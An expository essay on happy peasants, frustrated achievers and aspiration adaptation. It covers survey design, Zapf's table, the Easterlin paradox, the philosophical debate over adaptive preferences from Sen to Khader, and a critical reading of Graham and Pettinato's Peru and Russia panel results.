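# Happy Peasants, Frustrated Achievers and Aspiration Adaptation

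## What the surveys ask and what the finding says

"Happy peasants" and "frustrated achievers" are terms from the economics of happiness, where researchers ask people how well their lives are going and compare the answers with their circumstances. A happy peasant is a poor respondent who reports high well-being. A frustrated achiever is a respondent whose measured income has risen but who says the household's situation has worsened. Carol Graham, an economist at the Brookings Institution, paired the two terms and briefly stated the problem they pose in *Happy Peasants and Miserable Millionaires*, published by Brookings.

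Graham and Stefano Pettinato found both groups in household surveys from Peru and Russia. Graham (2011) writes in *Happiness Measures as a Guide to Development Policy?* that most of the very poor respondents reported high or fairly high well-being, while much wealthier people with better prospects reported more frustration with their economic and other circumstances. Richer people within a country are still happier on average than poorer people, so the finding concerns those who depart from the average. Graham offers three explanations and thinks all of them may be true at once. The contented poor may have cheerful temperaments. They may have lowered their expectations to fit their lives, while the expectations of people on the way up keep rising. Or restless people may be the ones who leave poverty, and they stay restless afterwards.

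The second explanation, aspiration adaptation, matters most to anyone who treats satisfaction as a goal. An aspiration is the level of income or achievement that a person regards as enough, and it adapts when it rises or falls after a change in the person's circumstances or in the people they compare themselves with. According to Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, 85% of the OECD countries that have a national well-being framework already use life satisfaction in it, and the British Treasury encourages officials to weigh the costs and benefits of policies by their effect on life satisfaction. Suppose a ministry or a computer system has to raise the average rating. If people rate their lives against what they regard as enough, the average can rise because conditions improve or because people settle for less, and the average alone doesn't show which happened.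 Graham warns that even where nobody intends it, the capacity to adapt, which protects individuals from misery, may also lead whole societies to tolerate bad health care, crime or corruption.

### The questions behind the numbers

Interviewers most often ask about life satisfaction, a person's own rating of life as a whole, today usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Many older surveys offered only four to seven possible answers. Others ask an open-ended happiness question such as "how happy are you with your life?" and leave the meaning of happiness to the respondent, who may think of this week's mood or of a whole life. Graham counts life satisfaction questions as open-ended too, because they name no standard, and she describes the answers to the two questions as closely correlated. The coefficients she cites, from British and Latin American data, lie between 0.50 and 0.56. One answer therefore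 accounts for between a quarter and a third of the variation in the other, so many people could be satisfied but not especially happy, or the reverse.

The ladder question comes from the psychologist Hadley Cantril, who was using it in interviews by 1959. In its original form, which Prati and Senik reproduce, the interviewer shows a picture of a ladder, explains that the top stands for "the best possible life for you" and the bottom for the worst, and asks where the respondent stands now. The Gallup World Poll, a survey in well over a hundred countries, uses a version with steps from 0 to 10. The two ends give respondents a standard that the open-ended questions lack, and encourage them to compare their lives with other lives.

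Researchers also ask about single parts of life, such as income, housing, work or health care. Adaptation can be easy to see in these answers, because researchers can often compare them with an independent measure of the same thing. Graham reports that Kenyans are as satisfied with their health care as Americans are, and that Guatemalans are more satisfied with theirs than Chileans are, although Chile's objective health standards are far higher. She and Eduardo Lora found that national norms explained differences in health satisfaction better than life expectancy or infant mortality did.

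The last question is whether the household is better or worse off than it was some years ago. The answer measures the respondent's perceived past mobility, which researchers can compare with the income recorded for the household in earlier rounds of the survey.

One person can give very different answers to different survey questions. Elena, an invented respondent, moved from a highland village to the edge of a large city five years ago. Her household's income has since risen by half, but the household is still in the poorest fifth of the country.

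| Question | Elena's answer | What she has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness, four possible answers | Fairly happy | Her children are well and she likes her neighbours |
| Life satisfaction, 0–10 | 7 | She has what she needs and never counted on much more |
| Ladder, 0–10 | 4 | The families whose flats she cleans |
| Satisfaction with health care, 0–10 | 8 | There is a clinic nearby; the village had none |
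| Satisfaction with income, 0–10 | 3 | Rent and school fees |
| Situation compared with five years ago | Worse | In the village the family grew its own food |

Elena counts as a happy peasant because her income is low and she rates her life satisfaction highly. She also counts as a frustrated achiever, because her income rose between two rounds of records and she reported a decline when asked about the past five years. A survey can therefore contain many people of each kind, including some who are both. Because the two definitions rely on different data, evidence about one group does not automatically apply to the other.

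The second definition also relies on memory, which can be inaccurate. Prati and Senik, in *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, compared current and recalled life satisfaction among more than 60,000 adults in the United States, France, Britain and Germany. On average, people understated how satisfied they had been and so overstated their improvement. Happy people overstated their improvement, while unhappy people overstated their decline. The study covered memories of satisfaction, and memories of household finances may not be biased in the same way. Still, it suggests that some frustrated achievers say things have got worse because they feel bad now, for reasons that may have little to do with the period they were asked about.

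The order of the questions also affects the answers. A respondent who has just been asked about money or work will answer the next question with those subjects in mind. In some waves of the World Values Survey, one of the main international sources, interviewers asked about financial satisfaction immediately before life satisfaction, and researchers who compare those waves with others have to correct for the difference in order.

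How many happy peasants a researcher finds also depends on whether the survey uses the ladder or open-ended questions. Graham, Soumya Chattopadhyay and Mario Picon compared answers to both kinds of question from the same people in a Gallup survey of Latin America. Ladder answers followed income more closely, within countries and still more across them. Two larger studies that Graham cites, one of 136,000 respondents in 132 countries and the other of 450,000 in the United States, found that income was also more strongly linked to ladder answers than to reported feelings on the previous day. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (2024), a later study by August Nilsson and colleagues, suggests that the ladder's wording may be part of the reason. A poor person with modest aspirations is thus more likely to appear content on an open-ended question than on a ladder. Graham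 recommends the ladder for consistent comparison between countries and open-ended questions for studying how happiness varies among cultures.

### Good conditions, bad conditions and Zapf's table

The German sociologists Wolfgang Zapf and Wolfgang Glatzer sorted respondents in a similar way well before Graham's surveys. They ran representative surveys of West Germany in 1978, 1980 and 1984, each with at least 2,000 respondents, and recorded both living conditions and people's judgements of them. Glatzer and Zapf (1984), in *Die Lebensqualität der Bundesbürger* ("The quality of life of West Germans"), divide both conditions and judgements into good and bad, which gives four positions.

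| | High satisfaction | Low satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Good conditions | Well-being | Dissonance (the "dissatisfaction dilemma") |
| Bad conditions | Adaptation (the "satisfaction paradox") | Deprivation |

The two sociologists saw the deprived as the traditional clients of social policy, the dissonant as a source of protest and change, and the adapted as often powerless and withdrawn from society. Their view of the adapted matters if satisfaction is a policy target, because a government that looked only at the right-hand column would find the deprived and overlook the adapted.

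The happy peasant belongs in the adaptation cell. The frustrated achiever fits less well, because the table records a person's position at one moment and the achiever is defined by a change. An engineer who has become rich and feels cheated belongs in the nearest cell, dissonance. But someone who has climbed from destitution to ordinary poverty and complains about it is a frustrated achiever by Graham's definition and deprived by Zapf's.

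In West Germany, few households combined high income with dissatisfaction or low income with high satisfaction. Glatzer and Zapf sorted households into fifths by income, adjusted for household size, and looked at satisfaction with household income. In the top fifth, 27% were highly satisfied and 3% dissatisfied; in the bottom fifth, 6% were highly satisfied and 26% rather dissatisfied. The 6% is far below Graham's majority of contented poor, but the questions differed. The German question concerned only income, the part of life in which a poor person has most reason to complain, and the 6% includes only people who chose the top of the scale. West Germany was also much richer and had a welfare state. The comparison gives no reason to doubt either survey, but it shows that the number of happy peasants depends heavily on the question and on where the analyst draws the line between high and low.

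The word "adaptation" also implies an explanation, but sorting people into the table's cells shows only that poor conditions and high satisfaction occur together. Zapf (1979), in *Lebensbedingungen und wahrgenommene Lebensqualität*, had given one of his types an even gloomier label, "resignation". Glatzer and Zapf list several possible reasons for loose links between conditions and satisfaction. People may resign themselves to their circumstances, feel social pressure to deny that they are dissatisfied, or answer questions they had never thought about. Well-off people may complain more because they are quicker to take up new standards. Measurement error would also weaken the link.

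Their evidence on comparison is stronger. The best predictor of satisfaction with income was how far respondents placed their household above or below an average citizen's, which mattered more than the income itself. People were also less satisfied the further they stood from the best income they still expected to reach. A perceived rise in income over the previous five years made no difference. Among people interviewed more than once, satisfaction rose with income only if their income had grown faster than other people's. Glatzer and Zapf concluded that not all citizens can be highly satisfied with their incomes at once, because one household's relative gain is another's loss.

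### Soldiers, treadmills and tunnels

The idea that people judge themselves against their neighbours had entered survey research through the American army. During the Second World War the sociologist Samuel Stouffer directed surveys of soldiers, which he later analysed in *The American Soldier*. One question was whether a soldier with ability had a good chance of promotion. Harvard Magazine's *Samuel Stouffer* (2019) recounts that men in the air corps gave more pessimistic answers than the military police, and educated soldiers were more pessimistic than poorly educated ones. Yet promotion was much more common in the air corps than in the military police. The standard explanation, which EBSCO repeats in its reference entry, is that each man compared himself with others in his own branch, and an airman without a promotion saw more promoted men around him than a military policeman did. Stouffer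 called the resulting grievance "relative deprivation", and sociologists call the people someone compares himself with a reference group.

Later writers have stretched the result a little. *Frustrated Achievers* (Graham and Pettinato, 2001), drawing on the sociologist Robert Merton, describes infantrymen instead of military police and treats satisfaction as the thing measured. The question quoted in Harvard Magazine was about an able soldier's chances in the army, so it measured men's opinions of the promotion system and did not directly measure their contentment with their lives. Taken at face value, the finding has the awkward implication that an army could improve its men's opinion of promotion by promoting fewer of them.

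In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied similar reasoning to progress in general. They described a "hedonic treadmill", on which people run after happiness but stay in place. *Greater Happiness for a Greater Number* explains that, in their view, happiness depends on the gap between what people want and what they have, and progress tends to raise wants along with possessions. Many later authors use the phrase for a slightly different process, hedonic adaptation, in which a feeling fades as its cause becomes familiar. Either process can happen without the other. A man may get used to his new car without wanting a better one, or want a better one while he still enjoys the one he has.

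Later evidence does not support a strict treadmill, in which lasting changes in happiness would be impossible. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* reports that people adapt fully to some large shocks, but that researchers have found lasting changes after unemployment and marriage. It also reports that individuals differ both in their usual level of happiness and in how quickly they return to it. Adaptation is therefore often partial, and its extent has to be measured in each case.

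In 1973, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people in a developing economy may welcome the success of others as a sign that they will do better too. He compared them to a driver stuck in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, the driver cheers up because he expects his own turn to come soon. If it never comes, he grows angrier than he was when nobody moved. Graham and Pettinato describe this optimism as temporary and strongest early in a country's development, with no set time before hope turns into frustration.

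On the reference-group account, a neighbour's promotion makes a person feel worse, but on the tunnel account it makes him feel better for a while. The accounts differ because a higher aspiration lowers satisfaction with the present, whereas a hopeful expectation, or prediction of what will happen, can raise it. A promise could therefore raise satisfaction without any change in conditions, at least until people noticed that it was not being kept.

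### The Easterlin paradox and its critics in 2026

Richard Easterlin, an economist then at the University of Pennsylvania, brought these ideas into economics in 1974. He gathered 30 surveys from 19 countries and found that richer people within a country were happier than poorer ones. But he found no clear sign that rich countries were happier than poor ones, or that people became happier as their country grew richer. Moses Abramovitz named this the Easterlin paradox in 1979, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir of Easterlin (2026).

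Easterlin's explanation was based on aspirations. The rich want more than the poor, but their aspirations differ less than their incomes do. For example, one person might earn 10,000 a year and consider 18,000 enough, while another earns 30,000 and considers 22,000 enough. The poorer person falls short by 8,000, and the richer one has 8,000 more than enough. A generation later, both incomes and both standards have risen by 20,000. The poorer person now earns 30,000, as much as the richer one used to, but still falls short by 8,000. Income therefore predicts satisfaction at each date, but average satisfaction stays the same.

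This account fits the frustrated achiever better than the happy peasant. In the example, the poor are dissatisfied because their standard stays close to the national one. For a peasant to be happy, his standard must be near or below his own income, perhaps because the people around him are as poor as he is.

The paradox has changed since 1974. Researchers now broadly agree that richer countries are happier, but they disagree about whether happiness rises with income over time. Kelsey O'Connor, Easterlin's former student and co-author, defends the modern version in *The Easterlin Paradox* (2026). He reviews work that he and Easterlin did on up to 123 countries and concludes that long-run income growth has no meaningful connection with long-run growth in happiness. Even on their largest estimate, an extra percentage point of economic growth every year would take about a century to raise average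 happiness by one point. Poor countries don't seem to be an exception. Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, but average life satisfaction fell. O'Connor also rejects the idea that rising standards must keep happiness constant. In most countries happiness rose over long periods, but at a pace unrelated to economic growth.

Easterlin's critics include the psychologist Ed Diener, the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven and the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers. Much of their disagreement with his side is over method. O'Connor insists on trends of at least ten years, because happiness falls in recessions and recovers with the economy, so a short series shows a link that a long one does not. A study of 2009–2019 described by the Economics Observatory, which barely meets O'Connor's minimum, found that growth still mattered for happiness in poor countries,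 while in rich ones any effect of income ran largely through social factors. O'Connor and Easterlin also separate out 13 formerly communist countries whose surveys began only after the collapse, when incomes and happiness were both recovering. This weakens the overall link between growth and happiness. O'Connor argues that a recovery is different from a trend, and adds that happiness did not recover sooner in the faster-growing economies within this group. If the ladder question draws attention to wealth, as Nilsson and colleagues suggest, studies that use Gallup's data may find a stronger link with income than studies of life satisfaction do.

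In the newest challenge, Prati and Senik accept the flat American trend but dispute its meaning. They argue that as lives improve, people may require more before they choose a given number, which researchers call scale shift. They estimated such shifts between 1959 and 2008 by comparing how Americans rated their lives at the time with how they later remembered them. In the corrected series, well-being rose alongside national income. In June 2026, the Financial Times' *The shrinking arguments for degrowth* presented this as evidence that growth still improves life in rich countries. Prati and Senik are more cautious, because how closely the corrected series follows income depends on what one assumes about the shift. They also accept that rising aspirations and a changing scale would produce the same pattern in the answers, and they do not try to estimate how much each contributes to the flat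 trend.

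## The objection to adapted satisfaction, from the 1980s

In the 1980s several economists and philosophers doubted that more satisfaction is a good thing, at least for people who have adapted to deprivation. Neither side in the debate over the Easterlin paradox needs to share this doubt. The objection would stand even if every survey answer were accurate, because a poor woman may be truly satisfied with her life, and say so, while she is ill, overworked and unable to leave.

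Suppose Daniel and Rosa live in the same mountain village on the same low income, and both rate their life satisfaction at 8 out of 10. Daniel spent ten years as a pharmacist in the capital before deciding he wanted a quieter life with fewer possessions, and his old employer would take him back. Rosa has never lived anywhere else and left school at nine. She has been anaemic for years. A clinic could treat her cheaply, but she has never heard of the treatment and thinks her tiredness is normal for a woman her age. Both are happy peasants in Graham's sense and belong in the adaptation cell of Zapf's table.

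### Sen on scaled-down desires

The economist Amartya Sen, then at Oxford, made the best-known version of the objection in two lectures at Cambridge. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, starts from economists' habit of equating a person's standard of living with "utility", which they used to mean happiness, the fulfilment of desires, or whatever a person's choices reveal. He examines each of these both as the thing that makes a life good and as a way of finding out which other things make it good.

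Sen accepts that happiness is valuable but denies that it is the only valuable thing. He describes a poor, exploited, overworked and ill person whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. If happiness were all that counted, this person would be living well, which Sen finds impossible to believe. Happiness is also not a reliable sign of what people value, because someone can say without contradiction that she still values a thing she lacks and has learnt to be happy without it.

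Desire is closer to valuing, but Sen argues that its strength depends on what a person dares to hope for. Downtrodden people "come to lack the courage to desire" things that luckier people expect as a matter of course. They may value those things just as much but fear disappointment. His examples are the battered slave, the broken unemployed, the hopeless destitute and the tamed housewife. Each may want little and get it, and a measure of fulfilled desires would then rank them beside confident people who want a great deal and get it. The economist Lionel Robbins had doubted that anyone could compare desires between people scientifically, whereas Sen argues that the comparison is possible but biased against those with the least hope.

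Choices are no better as a measure of welfare. They provide no common scale for comparing people, and people often choose for the sake of a cause or a relative instead of their own benefit.

Sen also rejects income as the measure of well-being. He imagines two poor people, one of whom earns and eats more but is worse nourished because of a parasitic disease and a fast metabolism. He concludes that well-being should be judged by what people manage to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of the community. He calls these achievements "functionings" and the ability to reach them "capabilities". Some capabilities cost more in a richer place. Adam Smith had observed that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on local custom. Some frustrated achievers may therefore have better grounds for complaint than the theory of rising aspirations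 implies. If a family's income rises by a fifth but the cost of living without shame rises by a third, the family is less able to afford to live that way.

On this account, Daniel and Rosa differ even though their incomes and ratings are the same. Daniel could earn a pharmacist's salary but does without it, while Rosa remains ill because she doesn't know that her illness can be treated.

A defender of satisfaction surveys could answer that Sen's targets were pleasure and desire, whereas a life satisfaction question asks people to evaluate their lives, which is closer to what Sen cares about than either. This defence works only in part, because people need a standard to rate their lives against, and they can lower that standard just as they can lower their desires. Sen would trust the valuations a person reaches on "serious and fearless reflection", and a survey interview gives Rosa neither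 the facts nor the time for that.

### Widows, widowers and the family bargain

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, applied the argument to families. Other writers had observed that a typical rural Indian woman would not understand a question about her personal welfare, or would answer it by describing how her family was doing. Some concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such a society. Sen disagreed, arguing that women's perceptions varied and could change quickly with politics or paid work, and that undernourishment harms a woman whether or not she has formed a view about it. He also argued that great inequalities often last by "making allies out of the deprived". He thought it reasonable for a woman with no prospect of large mercies to take pleasure in small ones, because this spares her constant frustration.

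But it can also leave her worse off. Sen compares the household to a bargain in which both partners gain by cooperating and must then divide the gains. In John Nash's standard model, the division depends on how each partner would fare if the bargain broke down. Sen says it also depends on how the partners perceive their own interests. Other things being equal, if one partner values her own well-being less, any resulting change in the division will reduce her share.

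He gives only the direction of this effect, but a calculation with Nash's formula illustrates it. Suppose a couple has ten units of food to divide, and neither gets anything unless they agree. The formula selects the division that maximizes the product of their gains, which is five units each. Suppose instead that the wife counts each unit her husband eats as a quarter of a unit gained for herself. If *w* is her share, her perceived gain is *w* + ¼(10 − *w*) and his is 10 − *w*. The product is largest when *w* is 3⅓. Her perceived gain is still five, although she has a third less food. If a surveyor asked only how well she thought she was doing, her answer would not change.

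Sen used population counts as evidence of the deprivation itself. India had about 93 women for every 100 men, compared with 102 in Africa. With the African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. The Indian ratio had fallen from 97.2 in 1901 to 93.5 in 1981. Together with studies of nutrition and medical care, these figures make a strong case that families and institutions neglected women and girls. This evidence doesn't include how satisfied the women were, so it supports only half of the claim that contentment hides deprivation.

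In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out a survey around Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. In his work of the 1980s, Sen drew attention to the answers of widows and widowers. Many widowers described their own health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Sen took this as a sign that the widows had come to accept their condition as normal.

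This striking contrast has other possible explanations. The widows and widowers may have differed in age, in what they meant by "indifferent" health, or in how willing they were to complain to an official. The question was also only about health, so the answers show at most that people can misjudge one part of their lives. Still, similar gaps appear elsewhere. Later Indian surveys found less self-reported illness in Bihar than in Kerala, where people live longer, and Graham found Guatemalans more content with their health care than Chileans. Part of the Indian gap may come from Kerala's better schools and more numerous doctors, which help people recognise and name an illness. That would also be a problem for the surveys, since Rosa's situation is the same.

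### Elster's fox

Sen objected to what contented people lack, but the philosopher Jon Elster was more concerned with how they came to be content. In *Sour Grapes* (1983) he used the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If satisfied wants are all that matters, nobody wrongs the fox by keeping the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. Elster replied that the fox stopped wanting them only because he could not have them, so his preference can hardly justify the arrangement that produced it. He called this process, which happens without the fox's awareness, adaptive preference formation.

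Elster contrasted sour grapes with character planning, in which someone sets out to change his own desires. A Stoic who trains himself to want less may end up wanting no more than the fox does, but his change is deliberate. Elster suggested some ways of telling the two apart. The fox belittles what he cannot have, while the planner is more likely to learn to appreciate what he has. The fox's taste for grapes should come back when someone lowers the branch. And if a person was free to choose otherwise all along, constraint probably did not produce his preference. The philosopher Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, added another test, arguing that the planner ends up with coherent preferences and the fox does not. A fox who still likes every other kind of sweet, ripe fruit has no reason to despise these grapes.

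The distinction also matters for frustrated achievers. Elster considered the possibility that the Industrial Revolution raised people's wants faster than their ability to satisfy them. Anyone who counted only satisfied wants would have to call this a loss, even if living standards rose. Elster thought this gave too much weight to people's earlier contentment, which they had reached with little choice.

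Daniel looks like a character planner if his story is true. If the pharmacy had dismissed him and he had decided a month later that city life was empty, he would be a fox. He would give the same rating of 8 in both cases, and he might not know himself which one was true.

Rosa's case is harder to classify. The fox belittled grapes he had seen and wanted, but Rosa had never heard of the treatment, so she never wanted it and had nothing to belittle. Many writers use "adaptive preference" more broadly, to include preferences formed within narrow limits from the start. In the strict sense, though, the term describes a way of dealing with disappointment, which the people Sen worried about most may never have had the chance to feel.

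### Sumner's two conditions

The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner tried to meet these objections while still letting people judge their own lives. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) he identified well-being with "authentic happiness". By happiness he meant roughly what life satisfaction questions ask about, together with the feelings that accompany satisfaction. Happiness is authentic if the person is informed and autonomous.

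To count as informed, a person needs to know only the facts that would change her view of how her life is going. Suppose a man is happy in his marriage but doesn't know that his wife is deceiving him. If the truth would destroy his happiness, that happiness is not a good measure of how well he is doing. If he would not mind, his ignorance makes no difference. The autonomy condition concerns the standard by which a person judges her life. Sumner would discount a rating if indoctrination or oppression had lowered the person's expectations and she had never been able to examine them. Without such reasons for doubt, he would take people at their word.

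Daniel meets both conditions. Whether Rosa meets them depends on how she would rate her life if she learnt that her anaemia could be treated. If she still gave it an 8, her ignorance would not count against the rating. If she lowered it to 5, the earlier 8 overstated her well-being, although she really was happy at the time.

Sumner's position is attractive because Rosa herself remains the judge, but it is difficult to apply. A survey records her actual rating, not the one she would give if she knew more. Telling her the news to find out would change what the survey was meant to measure, and her answer that day might reflect shock more than a settled opinion.

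The autonomy condition raises a deeper problem. Suppose Rosa hears about the treatment and is indifferent, because her mother taught her that a woman's health comes last. Sumner would want to know whether she had ever been free to question that lesson. But Daniel's parents taught him things too, perhaps including his contempt for money. Upbringing shapes everyone's standards, and deciding which kinds of upbringing spoil a person's judgement requires some view of what a good upbringing would have given her.

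### Nussbaum's list of capabilities

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum supplied such a view. She began with women she had met in India. One of them, Vasanti, had put up with a violent husband for years. Nussbaum writes in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* that Vasanti did not like the abuse but saw it as part of being a woman who depended on a man. It had not occurred to her that he was violating her rights. Nussbaum argues that a preference for putting up with abuse should not have the same role in social policy as a preference for protecting one's own body. She also thinks that something has gone wrong when a person does not see herself as a citizen with rights and equal worth.

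If some preferences deserve less weight than others, a government needs a way to tell which. Sen had left this open, saying that the capability approach was compatible with many different valuations. Nussbaum proposed a list of ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. She argued that a just society brings every citizen up to a minimum level of each, but does not have to make anyone use them. A person with enough food may still fast. Daniel is therefore above the minimum for health and income even if he never sees a doctor or earns another salary, while Rosa is below the minimum for health whatever she says about her life. A government can make both judgments without investigating how Daniel and Rosa came to be content.

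Nussbaum also describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were undernourished and had no reliable clean water. They had not protested, because they knew no other way of living. After a government programme brought them together to talk about their circumstances, they began to demand water, electricity and visits from a health worker. They were more discontented than before, and Nussbaum counts this as progress. A ministry that judged the programme by its effect on satisfaction might well have closed it.

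The obvious difficulty is deciding who writes the list. Nussbaum keeps its items general, leaves each society to specify them, and treats the list as open to revision. She also gives people's desires a supporting role, since those who have gained these capabilities seldom want to give them up. Even so, an outsider can use the list to tell Rosa that her life falls short in ways she has never complained about. This seems harmless for anaemia, which almost anyone would rather not have. It is more troubling for play or political participation, because Rosa could understand exactly what she was being offered and still not value it much.

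### In defence of contented people

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, the philosopher H. E. Baber (2017) rejects the premise that poor women prefer their bad conditions. Baber defends the view that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer, and argues that critics of this view confuse preferring with desiring. A woman may not desire better conditions, because she never thinks about them, and still rank them above the ones she has. Someone in Vasanti's position could rank a safe home with an income first, life with a violent husband second and destitution third. If only the last two are open to her, she stays with him, and her first preference goes unsatisfied. Baber therefore sees no need for a separate theory of deformed preferences, and argues that the woman is badly off by her own ranking, which is reason enough to change the institutions that keep her there.

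This is a strong reply to Nussbaum, but it does little to defend satisfaction scores. If Rosa can prefer to be healthy without desiring treatment, an interviewer can learn very little about her preferences from her contentment. Under Baber's theory, she would count as deprived as long as she would choose the treatment over her present state, even if she kept answering 8.

Donald Bruckner, another philosopher, accepts that preferences adapt but denies that this makes them suspect. People often fit their wishes to their opportunities. A music student who will never be a soloist comes to love teaching, and nobody thinks her love of teaching is suspect. Someone who held on to every ambition she could not fulfil would be miserable for no purpose. Bruckner proposes that we presume an adapted preference is rational and test it by whether the person endorses it on reflection.

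Bruckner acknowledges that it is hard to say how much reflection is enough. No one would pass a test that required full information about every alternative, but if a moment's thought were enough, Rosa would pass while knowing nothing about the treatment. He also distinguishes preferences that adapt to what is available from preferences that rest on false beliefs about the options, and Rosa falsely believes that her tiredness is normal. His defence would therefore cover her if she had learnt the facts and accepted village life, but it gives less support to her present rating. Daniel needs no special defence, but Bruckner can also excuse the version of him who lost his job, because a preference with an undignified origin may be sensible ten years later if he has thought about it and would not go back.

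Serene Khader worries instead about what happens when officials and aid workers decide that poor people's preferences are not really their own. She does not defend preference satisfaction, and she agrees that bad circumstances can lead people to want things that harm them. But in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, Khader (2009) argues that a lack of autonomy is the wrong diagnosis, because it fails to identify the preferences that trouble us and gives public institutions poor guidance. A woman can think hard about her situation and still choose something bad for her because the alternatives are worse. Khader concludes that nobody can identify a harmful adaptation without a theory of what is good for people. Her view is therefore closer to Nussbaum's than to Elster's or Sumner's.

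Her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) describes three mistakes that outsiders tend to make. They look for a flaw in a woman's psychology when the trouble is her lack of options. They see a mother give up one good thing to secure another and conclude that she doesn't care about herself. And they treat an unfamiliar way of life as a deprived one. Khader proposes that outsiders deliberate with the people concerned about what keeps them from a life they themselves would call flourishing. A visitor who did this with Rosa might learn that she has heard of the clinic after all, and that she needs a cheaper bus more than she needs to learn self-respect, because the fare would cost her a week's food.

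The oldest defence of wanting less comes from the Stoics and the Buddhists. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* connects the modern debate with the ancient Greek schools, and observes that few participants in the modern debate would deny all value to scaled-back desires. The Stoic teacher Epictetus, who was born into slavery, advised his students to wish for things to happen as they do happen. Buddhist teaching traces suffering to craving and trains people to weaken it. If these traditions are right, a person who wants little and is at peace has not accepted a worse life. She may see more clearly than the colleagues Daniel left behind in the capital, who will want larger flats as soon as they have paid for their current ones.

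Epictetus is also an awkward case for Sen, because he had been a slave and his modest desires were no sign of a broken spirit. Elster can accommodate him as a character planner. For someone who has never been able to choose, how to judge contentment depends more on who recommends it and why, since a teacher who lives by his own advice is in a different position from a landlord who urges contentment on his tenants.

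Neither tradition treats every want as dispensable. The Stoics held that health was not necessary for happiness, but they thought it reasonable to choose health over sickness. According to the traditional account, the Buddha tried starving himself and gave it up as useless. His monastic rules allow a monk to rely on others for robes, food, shelter and medicine. Rosa has no medicine, so she is below the standard set for monks, who have renounced almost everything else.

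## The household surveys in Peru and Russia, 1998–2002

To find out how common it is to be poor and content, and whether growing richer makes people discontented, a researcher needs to track the finances of the same households over time and ask their members how they view those finances. Few developing countries had such data in the 1990s. Graham and Pettinato obtained it for Peru and Russia, and based their claims about frustrated achievers on it.

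In Peru, Graham and Pettinato worked with the Instituto Cuánto, a Lima research firm that had surveyed the same group of households, known as a panel, since 1991, and some in Lima since 1985. For a pilot study in 1998 and 1999, interviewers asked 152 of the households about their economic progress. In *Assessing Hardship and Happiness* (1999), Graham and Pettinato reported a "striking absence of correlation" between the answers and the households' financial records. They then enlarged the group to 500 households for a survey in 2000, the basis of their 2001 paper. They had each household's expenditure records from 1991 to 2000, which they adjusted for prices and household size. The respondents were 53 years old on average, 86% lived in towns, and their households were slightly better off than those in the nationally representative sample.

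The main question, which measured perceived past mobility, was how the household's economic situation compared with ten to fifteen years earlier. Respondents could answer much worse, somewhat worse, the same, somewhat better or much better.

The Russian data came from the Russia Longitudinal Monitoring Survey, which interviewed over 10,000 people a year. Graham and Pettinato matched income records for 1995–1998 with the answers of more than 2,000 households to a question about how their situation had changed over the previous five years. In both Peru and Russia, they counted a respondent as a frustrated achiever if the household's measured expenditure or income had risen by at least 30% but the respondent said the household's situation had become worse or much worse.

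During these years, Peru was recovering from an economic crisis while Russia was in the middle of one. In the Peruvian panel, expenditure rose by 30% or more in 58% of households and fell by that much in 12%. In the Russian panel, incomes fell in 77% of households.

### What the gainers answered

Of the Peruvians whose expenditure had risen by 30% or more, 44% said they were worse off and only 30% said they were better off. In Russia, the share of negative answers was higher, at 72% even among households whose income had at least doubled.

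Graham and Pettinato accurately describe this as a strong negative skew among the people with the greatest gains, but a comparison with other households does not support the conclusion that gains made people gloomy. In Peru, 45% of all households gave a negative answer, so the gainers were no gloomier than everyone else. In Russia, 76% of the households whose income had fallen gave a negative answer, compared with 72% of those whose income had doubled.

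The full Peruvian results show how loosely the answers followed the records.

| Change in expenditure, 1991–2000 | Worse or much worse | Same | Better or much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 100% or more | 42.9% | 24.5% | 32.5% |
| Rise of 30–99% | 43.4% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Change of less than 30% | 44.6% | 22.7% | 32.6% |
| Fall of 30% or more | 56.9% | 19.0% | 24.2% |

People whose spending had doubled were no more likely to report an improvement than people whose spending had hardly changed. Only the households with the biggest losses stand out, and there were about 60 of them. The paper's text gives their share of negative answers as 55%, slightly below the figure in its table. With either figure, the gap between them and the gainers is too small to rule out chance with much confidence.

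After allowing for age, education and residence, Graham and Pettinato found no reliable link between a household's answer and its change in expenditure since 1991, but they did find one with its change since 1994. Households with higher expenditure also gave more positive answers. The answers were therefore related to recorded expenditure, but far less closely than one would expect if both measured the same thing.

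Graham and Pettinato also calculated a "mobility assessment discrepancy" by dividing each respondent's answer, scored from 1 to 5, by the household's place among five groups ranked by measured progress. A ratio below 1 was supposed to indicate frustration. But if everyone in the panel answered 3, whatever had happened to them, the ratio would be 3 for households that made the least progress and 0.6 for those that made the most. The biggest gainers would appear frustrated although they gave the same answer as everyone else. A low ratio therefore doesn't show whether success made a person discontented or their answer had nothing to do with success.

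### Town and country, rich and poor

Among the Peruvian gainers, 49% of townspeople but only 20% of country people said that their situation had worsened. Another 21% in the towns and 51% in the country said that it was the same. About 30% in each place reported an improvement, so the difference in complaints is weaker evidence that rural people are easier to please than it first appears.

Part of the difference may come from how people answer surveys. In the 1998 pilot, 28% of urban households and 3% of rural ones chose "much worse". Nobody in the poorest fifth chose it, although 47% of them said "worse". Graham and Pettinato suggested that rural and very poor people avoid strong answers because they expect less, and that urban respondents had more experience of surveys. If experience of surveys matters, some rural respondents seemed content only because they were reluctant to give strong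 answers.

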